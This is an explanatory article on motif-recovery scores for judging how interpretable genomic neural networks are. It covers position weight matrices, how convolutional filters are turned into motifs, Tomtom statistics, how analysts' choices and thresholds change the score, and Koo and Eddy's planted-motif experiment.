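# Scoring neurons by the known motifs they recover: what the score measures, where it misleads, and how to test interpretations without ground truth

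## Motifs, filters and neurons

A motif-recovery score measures how interpretable a neural network trained on DNA or protein sequences is. It counts how many of the network's individual neurons match a known motif, which is a short, recurring sequence pattern with a biological role that biologists have already found through experiments. Some versions instead count how many of the known motifs have a matching neuron. Most of the work comes from genomics, where networks predict from DNA sequence alone which proteins will bind to a stretch of DNA, or whether the cell keeps that stretch open or tightly packed. These networks predict well, and biologists want to know which patterns the predictions rest on. A neuron that matches a known motif may reveal one of these patterns, but whether it does depends on what a motif is and what a neuron in these networks computes.

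### Motifs and position weight matrices

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, or nucleotides: A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA at particular places, called binding sites, and increase or decrease the activity of nearby genes. The binding sites of a given factor are short, often between six and twenty letters, and they are similar but not identical, because the factor tolerates some substitutions and not others. A factor's motif is the pattern its binding sites share.

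AP-1 is a complex of proteins that helps regulate which DNA is open. Biologists write its motif as TGASTCA, where S is C or G. In *Basset*, a paper on a network that predicts which stretches of DNA are open in which cells, Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016) also describe a weaker variant, TTASTCA, and a preference for certain letters just outside the motif. When they inserted the full motif into random sequences, the network gave an average probability of 0.49 that the DNA would be open in one type of breast cell. With a T directly before the motif, the average fell to 0.25. With an A directly after it as well, the average fell to 0.10.

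A string like TGASTCA has no room for preferences of this graded kind. Biologists therefore usually describe a motif with a position weight matrix (PWM), a table with a row for each letter and a column for each position. *BLAMM*, a 2020 paper on fast motif searching, lays out the construction. It starts from a set of known sites, aligned one under another, and counts how often each letter occurs at each position. Adding a small number to every count (a pseudocount) keeps a letter that happens to be missing from getting a probability of zero. The counts then become probabilities, and the weight of letter *b* at position *j* is

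weight(*b*, *j*) = log₂ [ *p*(*b*, *j*) / *q*(*b*) ]

where *p* is the probability of the letter at that position in the sites and *q* is its probability in ordinary DNA. A typical choice for *q*, according to *Position Weight Matrix or Acyclic Probabilistic Finite Automaton*, is the letter's frequency in the genome under study.

Suppose a protein has twelve known sites, each four letters long. The table gives the count of each letter, with its weight in parentheses. The weights are calculated with a pseudocount of 1 and a background of 0.25 for every letter.

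| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (−2.0) | 0 (−2.0) | 7 (1.0) | 0 (−2.0) |
| C | 0 (−2.0) | 0 (−2.0) | 3 (0.0) | 12 (1.7) |
| G | 0 (−2.0) | 12 (1.7) | 1 (−1.0) | 0 (−2.0) |
| T | 12 (1.7) | 0 (−2.0) | 1 (−1.0) | 0 (−2.0) |

A sequence's score is the sum of the weights of its letters at each position. TGAC scores 1.7 + 1.7 + 1.0 + 1.7 = 6.1, TGCC scores 5.1, and TCAC, which has a mismatch at one of the strict positions, scores only 2.4. The weights are base-2 logarithms, so a score of 6.1 means that TGAC is 2 to the power 6.1, or about 69, times more likely among the sites than in background DNA. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the positions are independent.

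Papers usually show a motif as a sequence logo, a row of stacked letters in which the height of each stack shows how much that position matters. The height is 2 bits minus the entropy (unpredictability) of the letters at that position. In the example, the height is about 1 bit at positions 1, 2 and 4 and 0.25 bits at position 3, so a logo would show a tall T, G and C, with a short stack of mixed letters between the G and the C.

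A high PWM score does not mean that the protein will bind. *Inherent limitations of probabilistic models for protein-DNA binding specificity* points out that the matrix gives the probability of seeing a sequence among the bound sites, while people usually want the probability that a given sequence is bound. The sequence around the motif also matters. Kelley and colleagues tested how well their network could tell open from closed sequences when all of them had the AP-1 motif at their centre. It reached an average AUC of 0.86, whereas a model that used only the motif would have scored 0.5. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

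### Filters and layers

Researchers feed DNA to a network using one-hot encoding, which replaces each letter with a column of four numbers: a 1 in the row for that nucleotide and a 0 in the other three rows. A sequence of 600 letters, the length that Basset takes, becomes a table of 4 rows and 600 columns.

A convolutional network slides small weight matrices, called filters, along this table. At each position *i* the filter produces one number, its activation:

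activation(*i*) = max [ 0, *c* + Σⱼ Σ_b *W*(*b*, *j*) · *x*(*b*, *i* + *j* − 1) ]

Here *x* is the one-hot table, *W* is the filter and *c* is a constant the network learns along with *W*. Each column of *x* holds a single 1, so the double sum adds up one weight per position, which is how a PWM scores a site. The outer step, which sets negative values to zero, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

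If the invented matrix above were a filter (with *c* = 0), scanning it along AATGCCAT would give sums of −7.0, −3.3, 5.1, −6.0 and −5.0 for the five windows, and therefore activations of 0, 0, 5.1, 0 and 0, with the only nonzero activation at TGCC.

Many networks then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each window of neighbouring positions. In the example, pooling over all five positions leaves a single value, 5.1. This preserves the evidence of a good match but discards its exact position. The next layer has fewer numbers to process, and shifting the motif by a letter or two makes little difference.

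Unlike a PWM, a filter is not derived from a list of sites, and much of the later dispute stems from this difference. A filter's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them, together with all the other weights in the network, to reduce the error of the final prediction. Training does not reward a filter for holding a complete motif. To draw a filter as a motif, researchers typically collect the stretches of DNA that activate it strongly and count the letters in them.

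Later convolutional layers work the same way, except that their inputs are the previous layer's activations. A second-layer filter might respond when one first-layer filter is active and another is active a few positions further on. Basset has three convolutional layers, followed by two layers in which every neuron takes input from the whole preceding layer. It outputs 164 probabilities, one for each cell type.

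A neuron's receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect it, and it grows with depth. *EvoAug*, a paper on training genomic networks with artificially altered sequences, describes a network modelled on Basset with first-layer filters 19 letters wide, max-pooling over 3 positions, second-layer filters 11 positions wide, pooling over 4, and third-layer filters 7 positions wide. These sizes give the filters in the three layers receptive fields of 19, 51 and 132 letters. Only the first-layer weights apply to the letters themselves, so only first-layer filters can be read directly as something like a PWM.

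Neurons in a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, are even further removed from the DNA letters. A transformer stores a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. Its attention layers mix information between positions. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that predict gene regulation from DNA, describes this as capturing pairwise interactions across the full sequence. Between the attention layers are neurons that each take a weighted sum of the vector at one position and pass it through a simple non-linear function. Like a filter, such a neuron gives one activation per position. But its weights apply to a vector that may already hold information from hundreds of letters away, so they can't be read as a small matrix of A, C, G and T. We can only observe which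 inputs activate the neuron. "Unit" here means either a filter or a single neuron.

### Whole motifs and parts of motifs

A network can represent a whole motif in one unit or spread it across several units or layers that each hold a part. *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (Koo and Eddy, 2019) borrows the terms "localist" for the first kind of representation and "distributed" for the second.

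Their toy example has two first-layer filters, one that responds to CAC and one that responds to GTG. The sequence contains three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CACNNNGTG, where N is any letter. Neither filter represents a whole pattern. After max-pooling over 3 positions, however, the order and spacing of the two filters' activations still differ between the patterns, so second-layer filters can tell them apart, although CACNGTG could activate the same second-layer filter as CACGTG. With pooling over 20 positions, all three patterns produce the same activations, and the second layer can no longer distinguish them.

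Something similar happens in networks trained on real DNA. The protein CTCF, which helps organise the folding of the genome, has a binding site 19 letters long. The first-layer filters in Basset are also 19 letters wide, so one filter could in principle hold the whole site. But Kelley and colleagues found twelve filters devoted to CTCF, covering overlapping portions and variations of the motif.

Judging whether a network has found the right motifs requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the correct answer. Databases such as JASPAR and CIS-BP hold large collections of motifs from experiments, but they don't identify which motifs matter for a particular prediction. Koo and Eddy avoided this problem by planting known motifs in random DNA, so they knew which ones the network had to detect. For sequences from living cells, they couldn't be sure, so they used the known motifs of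 the transcription factors in each experiment and made the simplifying assumption that one motif is enough to describe where each factor binds.

### How filters came to stand for motifs

Convolutional networks for regulatory DNA took off in 2015 and 2016. *Deep learning approaches for noncoding variant prioritization in neurodegenerative diseases*, a review, names DeepBind, DeepSEA and Basset as three of the most influential early ones. DeepBind consisted of hundreds of separate models trained on sequences of up to 101 letters, and each model had a single convolutional layer that served as a motif detector. DeepSEA had three convolutional layers, took in 1,000 letters and predicted the results of 919 experiments at once. In *DanQ*, Quang and Xie (2016) joined a convolutional layer to a recurrent one, which processes a sequence in order and carries information forward. The filters were meant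 to capture the motifs, and the recurrent layer the rules for combining them.

Biologists had used PWMs for decades, and the first layer of the new networks did the same arithmetic, so drawing its filters as motifs was an obvious thing to try. The DeepBind paper displayed the network's detectors in a form that PWM users would recognise. Kelley and colleagues drew Basset's 300 first-layer filters as motifs and found a significant match in the CIS-BP database for 45% of them. The rest included fragments of known motifs and filters that responded to general composition, such as long runs of A and T. A year later Angermueller, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced *DeepCpG*, a network that predicts chemical marks on the DNA of single cells, and treated all 128 of its first-layer filters as discovered motifs. Only 20 matched a database entry, but 17 of those belonged to transcription factors with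 a known role in the predicted marks, which made the result look biologically sensible.

By 2019 Koo and Eddy could cite a dozen papers for the practice. They called it "a common method to validate a trained CNN" (convolutional neural network), but thought it rested on a misconception. DeepSEA's first-layer filters were only 8 letters wide, too short for many common motifs, yet it performed about as well as networks with filters of 19 letters or more. Its deeper layers could presumably combine partial motifs into whole ones. Nagai and colleagues, reviewing the field seven years later, agree that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs without special constraints.

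The networks described so far learn from labelled experiments. Newer DNA and protein language models learn from raw sequences by predicting letters hidden during training. The ESM models, first developed at Meta, are transformers that fill in missing amino acids, the twenty building blocks of proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, combines convolution with attention and was trained on genomes from all domains of life to predict the next letter of DNA. This approach has worked better for proteins than for regulatory DNA. Nagai and colleagues attribute the difference to evolution, which constrains a protein's sequence tightly but lets many different DNA sequences do the same regulatory job, so the few letters that matter are hard to distinguish from background variation.

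Researchers compare the activations of units in these models with biological annotations, because the models have no first layer of motif-sized filters that researchers could draw as logos. Some first use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into a larger set of features.

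## How a motif-recovery score is computed, and why it is attractive

Researchers usually compute a motif-recovery score by turning each first-layer filter into a matrix of letter probabilities, searching a database for motifs that resemble it, and reporting the share of filters with a match. The calculation is quick and needs no new experiments, which explains much of its appeal. But the same network can score quite differently depending on several choices researchers make in the calculation.

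### From a filter to a matrix

Koo and Eddy describe a typical procedure. They scanned each filter along every sequence in a held-out test set and found the position where the filter's activation was highest. If that activation was below 70% of the highest value the filter could reach, they discarded the sequence. From each remaining sequence, they cut out the 19-letter stretch of DNA that the filter covered at that position. These stretches were already aligned, so they counted the letters in each column and divided by the number of stretches to get a table of probabilities.

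The information content of each position, which is the height of its stack in a sequence logo, measures how strongly the stretches agree there:

information(*j*) = 2 + Σ_b *p*(*b*, *j*) · log₂ *p*(*b*, *j*)

Here *p*(*b*, *j*) is the share of stretches with letter *b* at position *j*. Suppose 100 stretches pass the threshold, and at the fifth position 70 have an A, 10 have a C, 10 a G and 10 a T. The sum is 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ −0.36 − 1.00 = −1.36, so the information content is about 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. It would be 2 bits if all 100 stretches had an A, and 0 if the four letters were equally common.

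The 2 in the formula assumes that ordinary DNA contains the four letters in equal amounts. *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model* (Pei, Hu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the 2 with the entropy of the actual background frequencies, so a column with the same mix of letters as the background scores 0.

Another method skips the sequences and uses the filter's weights directly. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* describes converting the weights in each column into probabilities with an operation like softmax, which makes the four numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1. Some of the resulting matrices resembled the motifs of well-studied proteins such as CTCF and SOX9. However, the result depends on the overall size of the weights. Doubling every weight in a filter makes its matrix look sharper, even if halving the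 next layer's weights keeps the network's predictions the same.

### Comparing the matrix with known motifs

The standard program for the comparison is Tomtom. *Quantifying similarity between motifs* (Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2007) introduced it for biologists who had found a pattern in a set of sequences and wanted to know whether it resembled a known motif. A filter's matrix has the same form as any other motif, so Tomtom can also take it as input.

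Tomtom slides the filter's matrix along each motif in the database and compares the columns that overlap. By default it uses the Euclidean distance between two columns *X* and *Y*, with a minus sign so that higher scores mean greater similarity:

score(*X*, *Y*) = −√ Σ_b (*X*(*b*) − *Y*(*b*))²

The column from the example above, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for A, C, G and T, scores −0.28 against a database column of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. It scores −0.85 against a column that prefers T as strongly as the filter prefers A. Identical columns score 0. Tomtom adds the scores of the overlapping columns to get the alignment's total score.

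A total of −3, for example, means little on its own, because it could come from a mediocre match over many columns or a bad match over a few. Tomtom therefore converts the total into a p-value, the probability that random columns would score at least as well. It calculates this probability by comparing each column of the filter with every column in the database and combining the results, assuming that columns are independent.

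There are many ways to align two motifs, and some will look good by luck. A filter of 19 letters and a motif of 10 letters can overlap at 28 different offsets. DNA has two strands, and a protein's site can lie on either, so Tomtom also tries the motif in reverse, for 56 alignments in all. It keeps the alignment with the lowest p-value, *P*, and corrects for the number of alignments tried, *N*:

motif p-value = 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*

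If the best of the 56 alignments has a p-value of 0.0001, the corrected value is about 0.0056.

Searching a database of many motifs further raises the chance of a good match by luck. The E-value corrects for this by multiplying the motif p-value by the number of motifs in the database. This gives the number of matches at least as good that we should expect if the database were random. *Tomtom-lite* (Schreiber, 2025), a paper on a faster version of Tomtom, reports that JASPAR's 2024 edition has 2,346 entries. With that many entries, a motif p-value of 0.0056 becomes an E-value of about 13, so the match is not significant. To reach an E-value of 0.1, the best alignment would need a p-value below one in a million.

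Koo and Eddy accepted matches with an E-value of up to 0.1. At this cutoff, a meaningless filter would have 0.1 chance matches on average. Their networks had 30 first-layer filters, so a network that had learned nothing in those filters would still produce about 3 matches, for a score of roughly 10%. One network they trained on DNA from living cells scored 23%, or about 7 of its 30 filters, and two or three of those matches could easily be due to chance.

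This estimate is approximate. Databases contain groups of similar motifs, so chance matches tend to fall on the same few filters, and fewer than 3 filters may be affected. But some filters respond to long runs of A and T. These could match more often than the E-value implies, because it assumes that columns are independent and theirs resemble one another.

Many papers use q-values instead. A q-value is a false discovery rate, so if we accept every match with a q-value of 0.05 or lower, about 5% of the accepted matches are probably due to chance. Angermueller and colleagues used this cutoff when they matched 20 of DeepCpG's 128 filters, so we should expect about one of the 20 to be spurious. Pei and colleagues accepted q-values up to 0.1 and matched 108 filters in one of their networks, which implies around 11 spurious matches. These counts are rough because the rate applies to pairs of a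 filter and a motif, and one filter can match several motifs.

Tomtom works well as a statistical tool. Gupta and colleagues shuffled the columns of the 292 motifs in the TRANSFAC database and ran Tomtom on the results 1,000 times. The p-values were rarely off by more than a factor of two from what random data should give. They also rebuilt JASPAR motifs from small samples of their known binding sites and searched for the originals. The correct motif was the best match, with an E-value of 0.01 or lower, in 92.7% of searches using five sites and 99.0% of those using ten. Those searches started from real binding sites, though, whereas a filter's matrix comes from whatever stretches of DNA activate the filter.

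### What counts as success

The simplest score is the any-match score, which counts a filter as a success if it matches anything in the database. A relevant-match score counts only matches to motifs that researchers know or presume to matter for the network's task. Koo and Eddy trained networks to predict where 12 transcription factors bind in living cells. In a network with max-pooling over 4 positions, 75% of the first-layer filters matched something in JASPAR, but only 51% matched the motif of one of the 12 factors. The other matches, about 7 of the 30 filters, were to motifs of proteins whose binding the network wasn't trained to predict. Some of these may be chance matches, and others may be motifs the filters really learned because the proteins often bind near one of the 12, but the any-match score counts both as successes.

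The relevant-match score is also less affected by chance. The relevant motifs are usually a small part of the database, so most chance matches will be to other motifs and won't count.

Recovering relevant motifs is a stronger test if researchers decide which ones are relevant before they look for matches. Koo and Eddy had their 12 factors before they trained anything. Angermueller and colleagues matched their filters first and then looked for links between the matched factors and DNA methylation, the chemical mark that DeepCpG predicts. They found links for 17 of the 20, and 13 of the matched motifs belonged to factors that earlier work had shown to interact with the main methylation enzymes. This is encouraging, but a literature search will turn up a plausible connection for a fair number of transcription factors because they take part in many processes.

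Both scores are fractions of the filters, so neither measures how many of the relevant motifs have at least one matching filter. If all 30 filters matched the motif of MAX, one of the 12 factors, the network would score 100% on relevant matches but cover only that motif. Koo and Eddy saw a milder version of this. With max-pooling over 25 positions, 75% of the filters matched a relevant motif, yet the network struggled to detect the motifs of three factors, Arid3, SP1 and STAT1. It detected them when it had 120 filters instead of 30. Koo and Eddy attribute this to luck in the starting weights, since with more filters, one is more likely to start close to a motif that is hard to find.

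Adding filters can lower the share that have a relevant match while raising the number that do. When Koo and Eddy increased the number of filters from 30 to 120 on artificial sequences, the share fell from 98% to 89%, but the number of matching filters rose from about 29 to about 106. The filters that found motifs early in training reduced the error, which left the rest with little to learn. A biologist who wants a list of the motifs in the data would prefer the larger network, although its score is lower.

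### How the analyst's choices move the score

The activation threshold determines which stretches of DNA go into the matrix. Koo and Eddy used 70% of the maximum activation, while Angermueller and colleagues used half. *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, a study of the cells that produce insulin, also used half, a rule it took from Basset.

For example, if we use the four-letter matrix from the twelve invented binding sites as a filter, its highest possible activation is 6.1, for TGAC.

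| Stretch of DNA | Activation | Share of maximum | Kept at 70% | Kept at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGAC | 6.1 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| TGCC | 5.1 | 84% | Yes | Yes |
| TGGC | 4.1 | 67% | No | Yes |
| TGTC | 4.1 | 67% | No | Yes |
| TCAC | 2.4 | 39% | No | No |

In random DNA, all four-letter stretches are about equally common. If we keep every stretch above 70%, the third column of the matrix is half A and half C, and its information content is 1 bit. If we keep every stretch above 50%, the third column has equal shares of all four letters, and its information content is 0. The filter is the same, but its preference for A has disappeared from the matrix. At both thresholds, the other three columns appear to allow only one letter, with 2 bits each, whereas in the binding sites they had about 1 bit each.

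The rules also differ in how many stretches they keep and how they define the maximum. Koo and Eddy kept at most one stretch per sequence, the one with the highest activation, which in this example would favour TGAC and bring back some of the preference for A. Angermueller and colleagues kept every stretch above the threshold. For the maximum, Koo and Eddy used the highest activation possible in principle, while Angermueller and colleagues used the highest they observed. There are about 275 billion possible sequences of 19 letters, so the ideal one for a given filter may not occur in the data. In that case, 70% of the possible maximum is a stricter threshold than 70% of the observed one.

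Researchers also have to choose a cutoff for a match. In *What should I use as a threshold of significance for q-value?*, a reply on the support forum for Tomtom's users, CharlesEGrant (2016) gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the traditional range for q-values but adds that all thresholds are "to some degree arbitrary". He suggests choosing one according to how many false positives a researcher can follow up in the laboratory. Tomtom's default is much looser. According to the MEME Suite manual, the program lists every match with a q-value of up to 0.5, and at that threshold half of the listed matches may be due to chance. Researchers who count everything in the default output will get an inflated score.

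Pei and colleagues dealt with this by treating matches with a q-value below 0.0001 as high-confidence and the rest, up to 0.1, as low-confidence. By contrast, *Interpretable prediction models for widespread m6A RNA modification across cell lines* presents matches with p-values below 0.05 as significant. Its networks predict a chemical mark on RNA and have 64 first-layer filters each. For each group of cells, the paper compares one motif from a conventional motif-finding program with the network's filters. Comparing one motif with 64 meaningless filters at this cutoff should produce about 3 matches by chance, so a match is weak evidence unless its p-value is far below the cutoff.

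The score also depends on the size of the database. Suppose a filter matches a motif with a p-value of 0.0001. Against all 2,346 entries in JASPAR, the E-value is 0.23, which fails Koo and Eddy's cutoff. Against a list of 12 relevant motifs, it is 0.0012, which passes. *ATtRACT*, a paper on a database of RNA-binding proteins, presents this dependence as a reason to let users search only part of the collection, such as the motifs from one organism. This is sensible if the researcher picks the subset before seeing the results. Trying several subsets and reporting the best one would produce matches that are due to chance.

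Even the p-value can change with the database, because Tomtom uses the database to estimate what random columns look like. In a 2018 forum question, *Does the number of query or target motifs affect the Tomtom p-value?*, a user reported different p-values for the same pair of motifs in two runs. The target file in one run contained only two motifs, which gave Tomtom very little to estimate from. The program version may also matter. An older manual hosted by the Institut Pasteur gives the E-value as the p-value times twice the number of motifs in the database, whereas Gupta and colleagues multiplied the p-value by the number of motifs.

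Finally, researchers can score one network or many. The pancreatic-islet study trained 1,000 networks and reported the motifs that matched a filter in at least 50 of them. This protects against chance results from a single training run, but a motif could be reported even if 95% of the networks had no matching filter.

### The case for the score

The simplest reason to use the score is that it is fast to compute. When Schreiber compared all of JASPAR's 2024 edition with itself, about 5.5 million pairs of motifs, the original Tomtom took about 40 minutes and his version took about 6 seconds. At that rate, matching the 300 first-layer filters of a network like Basset against the database would take less than a second. An experiment to check a single binding site takes far longer, so it makes sense to start with the database.

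The score is also a number, which allows comparisons that would be hard to make by looking at logos. Koo and Eddy could change the pooling or the filter width, train each design five times, and see whether the share of matched filters changed by more than it varied between runs. Such comparisons now influence how researchers build networks. *ExplaiNN* describes a network for genomics that uses an exponential function in its first layer instead of the usual ReLU, because earlier work had found that it recovered motifs better. In *FUN-PROSE*, a paper on a network that predicts gene activity in fungi, Nambiar, Dubinkina and colleagues (2023) chose not to try filters shorter than 9 letters because shorter motifs would be harder to interpret.

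But the comparison is fair only if the threshold, cutoff and database are the same, and it can mislead even then, as the effect of adding filters shows. DeepCpG's 16% and Koo and Eddy's 75% come from different procedures, so we can't conclude from them that one network is more interpretable than the other. The comparison also assumes that a network with a higher score has learned the right motifs better, which researchers can check by planting known motifs in artificial sequences.

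Perhaps the most persuasive argument for the score is that it relies on facts biologists established independently of the network. The networks in these studies learn from sequences and experimental measurements, without access to JASPAR or CIS-BP. If a filter closely resembles the CTCF motif, it is much more likely that the network learned the pattern from its training data than that the match is a coincidence.

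This argument is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw. A match is evidence that a filter detects a pattern, but not that the network's predictions depend on that filter. Koo and Eddy point out that a network may give some filters very little weight, and that a filter's logo doesn't show how later layers combine it with others. Testing for this dependence requires an intervention, such as disabling the filter and measuring how the predictions change.

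A non-match is also weaker evidence than a match, because the filter may have learned noise, part of a motif, or a real motif that is missing from the database. Nambiar and colleagues describe the patterns in their network that did not agree with existing knowledge as either novel biology or indirect correlations. Both are possible, but if researchers count matches as confirmation and non-matches as potential discoveries, no result can count against the network. The weight a non-match deserves depends on how complete the database is.

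A match is also useful after scoring, because it gives the pattern a name that can suggest an experiment. Koo and Eddy, who are otherwise critical of the practice, accept that finding relevant motifs can help to generate hypotheses even when nobody fully understands the network. In DeepCpG, for example, three of the 20 matched motifs belonged to Foxa2, Srf and Zfp637, factors with no clear connection to methylation. Angermueller and colleagues then found that the Foxa2 and Zfp637 motifs were associated with methylation that varies more from cell to cell. A laboratory could follow this up by reducing the amount of either protein in a group of cells and measuring whether the variation changes.

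The score doesn't need to be very accurate for this use. A list of 20 candidates with one or two spurious entries is still a good starting point, as long as someone does the experiments. Problems arise when a paper presents the matches as proof that the network is interpretable without testing them further.

### Biology as a testbed for interpretability

Some researchers claim more broadly that biology is an especially good place to develop methods for interpreting neural networks in general. The blog post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* says, "Biology gives you the ground truth that language lacks." If researchers find a part of a language model that appears to represent sarcasm, they can show examples that activate it, but they have no independent catalogue of the concepts that a language model ought to contain. Biologists have spent decades compiling such catalogues for cells,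 including databases of which genes work together, maps of which genes regulate which others, and results from large experiments that disable genes one at a time.

One paper studies Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. In one experiment, switching off a Geneformer feature that the databases linked to DNA repair made a feature in the next layer, linked to the response to DNA damage, less active. Cell biologists already knew that these two processes are connected, so the result could be compared with an outside fact. But the confirmation is less striking because the two features shared 113 database terms, and features that involve the same genes may well depend on each other for simpler reasons.

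If a method gives wrong answers about DNA, where we can check many of them, we have less reason to trust it on language, where we mostly can't. But the catalogues describe cells, and an interpretation is a claim about a network. JASPAR records that CTCF prefers a certain sequence, but not whether a particular network relies on that preference or on some other pattern that happens to predict the same measurements.

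The post also warns against judging a model only by the features that match existing labels. Of the 20 most connected features in one layer of Geneformer, 40% had no label in any of the databases, so an earlier analysis limited to labelled features had missed them.

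## What the score gets wrong when the correct motifs are known

The motif-recovery score can be too high, because a filter can match a motif that is irrelevant to the network's task. It can also be too low, because a network can detect a motif accurately even though none of its first-layer filters matches it. We know this mainly from an experiment by Koo and Eddy, who planted known motifs in artificial DNA, trained networks of different designs to detect them, and compared the networks' scores with the planted motifs.

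### The experiment

Koo and Eddy generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters, with all four letters equally likely, and planted between one and five motifs in each. They drew the motifs from a pool of 12 transcription factors, chosen from JASPAR to be diverse, and planted them in either orientation. They sampled each planted copy from the factor's matrix, so copies of the same motif varied as real binding sites do. The networks made 12 yes-or-no predictions for each sequence, one per factor. Koo and Eddy used 17,500 sequences for training, 2,500 to choose which version of the network to keep, and 5,000 for testing.

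The labels are slightly inaccurate because random DNA sometimes contains a motif by chance but is still labeled as lacking it. Even a perfect detector would therefore appear to make some mistakes.

The standard network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters wide, and 128 second-layer filters, each 5 positions wide. Max-pooling followed each of these layers, and a fully connected layer of 512 neurons fed the 12 outputs. Koo and Eddy varied the size of the first pooling window from 1 (no pooling) to 100. They chose the second window to make the product of the two sizes 100, so every design passed the same number of values to the fully connected layer. They named each design after its first window size, so CNN-4 pools over 4 positions after the first layer and 25 after the second. They trained each design five times and compared the first-layer filters with JASPAR using Tomtom.

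The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Network | Average AUC | Filters that match any JASPAR motif | Filters that match a planted motif | Share of matching filters that match no planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-1 | 0.972 | 24.0% | 0.7% | 97% |
| CNN-2 | 0.966 | 24.0% | 0.7% | 97% |
| CNN-4 | 0.955 | 45.3% | 12.7% | 72% |
| CNN-10 | 0.964 | 98.7% | 97.3% | 1% |
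| CNN-25 | 0.973 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 1% |
| CNN-50 | 0.961 | 93.3% | 92.0% | 1% |
| CNN-100 | 0.958 | 88.7% | 88.0% | 1% |

All seven designs predict about equally well, but the share of filters that match a planted motif runs from under 1% to 98%.

### Matches to the wrong motif

In CNN-4, about 14 of the 30 filters match something in JASPAR, but only about 4 match a planted motif. The other 10, or 72% of the matching filters, match motifs that Koo and Eddy never planted. On real DNA, a researcher could suggest that these filters had picked up the motif of another protein that binds nearby. That explanation doesn't work here, because the labels depend only on the 12 planted motifs and the rest of each sequence is random.

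Chance explains some of the false matches, since 30 meaningless filters should produce about 3 matches at Koo and Eddy's cutoff. CNN-4 has roughly three times that many false matches, and CNN-1 and CNN-2 have about twice that many.

Many of the rest probably come from filters that hold fragments of motifs. Three or four letters in a row occur in the motifs of many different proteins, so a fragment can resemble the wrong motif as closely as the one it came from. Koo and Eddy's most extreme design, with filters only 3 letters wide, supports this explanation. These filters were too short to hold any of the planted motifs, and none matched any of them. But with pooling over 2 positions, 23% of the filters matched something in JASPAR, almost the same share as in CNN-1, whose filters were 19 letters wide.

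Some of the false matches may also be near misses. JASPAR contains families of related proteins with very similar motifs, so a filter with an incomplete motif could barely match one member of a family and narrowly miss the cutoff for the member that Koo and Eddy planted. They don't report how often this happened. A near miss would be less misleading than a match to an unrelated protein, since it would still lead a biologist to the right family.

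In the networks that pooled over 10 or more positions, nearly every filter matched something, and only about 1% of the matching filters lacked a planted match. A high any-match score was therefore good evidence in this experiment that the matches were correct. In the networks with low scores, most of the matching filters were wrong. This matters because published scores tend to be low. Koo and Eddy note that the few earlier studies that counted matches, including the one on Basset, found them for fewer than half of the filters.

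A filter can match a planted motif while holding only part of it. In another design, with 9-letter filters and pooling over 25 positions, 98% of the filters matched a planted motif, although the motifs of four factors (MEF2A, SRF, STAT1 and CEBPB) were too long for the filters to capture in full. Tomtom compares only the columns that overlap, so half of a long motif can be enough for a match. This network had an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.973 for a network with the same pooling and 19-letter filters. Koo and Eddy think the missing letters are the likely reason for the difference.

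### Motifs that the score misses

CNN-1 and CNN-25 have nearly identical AUCs, 0.972 and 0.973. But 98% of CNN-25's first-layer filters match a planted motif, compared with 0.7% of CNN-1's (one of 150 filters across five networks). A researcher who saw only these match rates would conclude that CNN-25 had learned the motifs and CNN-1 had not.

CNN-1 must have learned the planted motifs too, because nothing else in the sequences could produce an AUC of 0.97. Koo and Eddy found them in its second layer. Second-layer filters are usually hard to draw as motifs, because pooling between the layers discards the exact positions of the first layer's activations. CNN-1 has no pooling there, so they could collect and align the stretches of DNA that activated each second-layer filter, as they had for the first layer. Of the 128 second-layer filters, 90.0% matched something in JASPAR and 84.7% matched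 a planted motif. The same network therefore scores 0.7% on its first layer and 84.7% on its second.

*Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, a 2018 review, had already noted that several neurons often describe a pattern together, in which case pictures of what single neurons detect may not be informative. Koo and Eddy measured how much a score based on single filters could miss and worked out which designs cause the problem.

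### Why training leaves motifs unfinished

Koo and Eddy argue that a filter stops improving once later layers can assemble whole motifs from the parts that it and other filters already detect. Their toy example of the CAC and GTG filters shows when later layers can do this.

To simplify, suppose that each filter gives a 1 at the first letter of its triplet and a 0 everywhere else, and that each pattern starts at the first letter of a pooling window. With windows of 3 positions, the values after pooling are:

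| Pattern | CAC filter | GTG filter |
|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| GTGCAC | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| CACNNNGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| CACNGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

A second-layer filter that covers three pooled positions can detect CACGTG by giving a positive weight to CAC in the first position and to GTG in the second. Other second-layer filters can detect GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG in the same way. The last pattern, CACNGTG, is ambiguous because it gives the same values as CACGTG if it starts at the first or second letter of a window, and the same values as CACNNNGTG if it starts at the third. Koo and Eddy suggest that a network can resolve this ambiguity by storing more of the pattern in each first-layer filter or by using additional filters.

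With windows of 20 positions, CAC and GTG usually fall in the same window whatever their order and spacing. The second layer can then detect only that both triplets occur within about 20 letters of each other, which is poor evidence for CACGTG. In random DNA, about 7% of such windows contain both triplets, but only about 0.5% contain CACGTG. A sequence of 200 letters has ten windows, so about half of random sequences that long would have both triplets in at least one window. A network with this much pooling can be accurate only if a single first-layer filter contains all of CACGTG.

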